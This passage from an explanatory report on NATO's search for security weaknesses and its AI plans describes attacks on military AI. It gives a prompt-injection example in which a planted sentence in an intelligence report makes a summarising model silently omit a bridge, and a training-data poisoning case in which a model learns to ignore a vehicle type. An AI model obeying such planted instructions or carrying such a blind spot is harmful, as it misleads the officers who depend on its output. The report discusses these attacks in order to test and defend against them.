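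The eastern network adds a physical risk, because an enemy soldier in a largely unmanned zone could pick up a sensor and try to extract the keys it uses to connect. Testers would have to assume that the enemy already has some of the equipment and check how far into the network an attacker could get with it.

AI models also have weaknesses that an ordinary code search would miss. Suppose an officer asks a language model to summarise 200 intelligence reports, and an adversary has planted a sentence in one of them telling the model to leave out any mention of a certain bridge. The model may follow that instruction and give the officer a fluent summary that omits the bridge. This attack is called prompt injection. Every program involved might be working as intended, so a scanner would find no missing patch.

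Testers can look for this weakness by planting many such instructions and counting how often the model follows them. If it resists 300 varied attempts, they can be about 95% confident that it would follow fewer than 1% of similar ones. They would know much less about a cleverer attack of another kind. They would also have to repeat the test for each model, which would be a recurring job because Maven can run any model.

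An adversary could also tamper with a model's training data so that the model ignores a certain type of vehicle. Code review would probably not reveal this either. Testers would have to run the model on many images and look for unexplained failures, which is slow and may miss a failure that only a rare image triggers.

### Who connects the search to the wider plans

The 2021 strategy comes closest to officially linking the practice to NATO's wider plans for AI. In it, NATO expected adversaries to exploit defects in its AI and said it should use "AI-enabled Cyber Defence applications" to help protect against this. NATO also called for security audits to stress-test AI systems. But these passages are about protecting AI, while the search that officials described in 2026 covers NATO's systems in general. The strategy also predates the models now used for the search.

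The search is less closely connected to the later documents. The 2024 revision encourages more uses of AI in the NATO Enterprise without naming this one, and the Rapid Adoption Action Plan covers new products of all kinds. The Ankara sentence on powerful AI models is broad enough to include Maven as well as the search. In their headline and summary, DiMolfetta and Konkel mention the search alongside rising spending and recent intrusions rather than NATO's AI strategy.

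Writing in a personal capacity in Wavell Room's *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal*, David and two colleagues from the Maven team connect Maven to the adoption plan and propose a shared library of code for the alliance. They argue that if Estonia developed a good algorithm for cyber defence, every other member should be able to adapt it. A shared library would also spread any flaw in the algorithm to every country that used it, so members would need to search the code for flaws before sharing it.

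The clearest connection between the practice and NATO's wider AI plans is that the same agency and official work on both. NCIA bought Maven and also gets OpenAI's models, and Ellermann-Kingombe is responsible for both cyber policy and digital transformation. NCIA and Ellermann-Kingombe could require a search for weaknesses in each new AI system before it goes into service, without waiting for another strategy.
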